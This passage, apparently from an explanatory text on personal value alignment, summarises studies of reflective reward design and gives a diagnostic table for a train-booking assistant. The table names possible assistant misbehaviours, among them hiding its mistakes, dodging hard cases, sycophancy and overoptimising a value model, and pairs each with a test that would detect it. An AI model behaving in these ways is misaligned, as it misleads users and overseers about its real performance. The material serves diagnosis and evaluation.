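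| Small network trained on 30 of the person's own labels | 59% | 79% |
| Small network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

Reflection helped in both studies, although the second was very small. For respect, the dialogue did better with four clips than a network trained on 30 labels. People used 12 different features to judge respect, and only one pair of participants used the same set, which may explain why pooling everyone's labels did no better than chance. People agreed more about the driving dilemmas, where the ordinary networks did better than the dialogue.

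The dialogue may also have changed the values it was measuring. In interviews, several people said that the system's suggestions had led them to revise what they meant by respect. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), a longer account of the same studies, explains that the comparison model used only what people had said before the reflection. But people labelled the held-out cases after the whole dialogue, so some of the gain could come from the comparison model predicting views that people no longer held. Collecting labels before and after the dialogue would show how much. The researchers also did not train an agent on the resulting value models.

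The train company should therefore collect held-out choices before the passenger reads the value model and again after she has corrected it. If her corrections improve predictions of both sets of choices, they probably fixed an error in the model. If they improve predictions of only the later set, reading the model may have changed her mind. If she approves of the model but the assistant still predicts her choices badly, she may be wrong about her own reasons, or the assistant may not be using the model it showed her.

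### From symptom to fault

| Symptom | Likely fault | Test that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections fall, but audited bookings are as bad as before and she never saw the better trains | The assistant hides its mistakes | Show every train for a random half of journeys and see whether corrections rise on those |
| Corrections fall and errors remain, although she saw the better trains | She has given up | Make correcting easier, and ask her why she stopped |
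| Corrections fall while the assistant hands back more journeys | It avoids hard cases | Have it choose a train for every journey in a fixed set |
| Corrections fall, but the value model hasn't moved | She has changed | Repeat her old held-out choices, and compare her group with passengers who book for themselves |
| Ratings are high at booking and low after the journey | Training rewards a good first impression | Collect ratings after the journey, with the other trains on display |
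| The assistant agrees with her whether she is right or wrong | Sycophancy | Use paired messages, with and without her profile |
| Her answers vary with when and how the assistant asks | The learning process is riggable | Set the time and wording of questions at random |
| The value model's scores rise while predictions of her held-out choices don't improve | Overoptimisation | Have her rate top-scoring and randomly chosen journeys without seeing the scores |
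| Old preferences persist after many corrections | The value model updates too slowly, or old notes still guide the assistant | Plant a lasting change and count the corrections it needs |
| One unusual day alters later bookings | The value model updates too fast | Plant a one-day exception |
| She makes the same correction again and again | A feature is missing | Let her read the value model and explain, add the feature, and test on new held-out choices |
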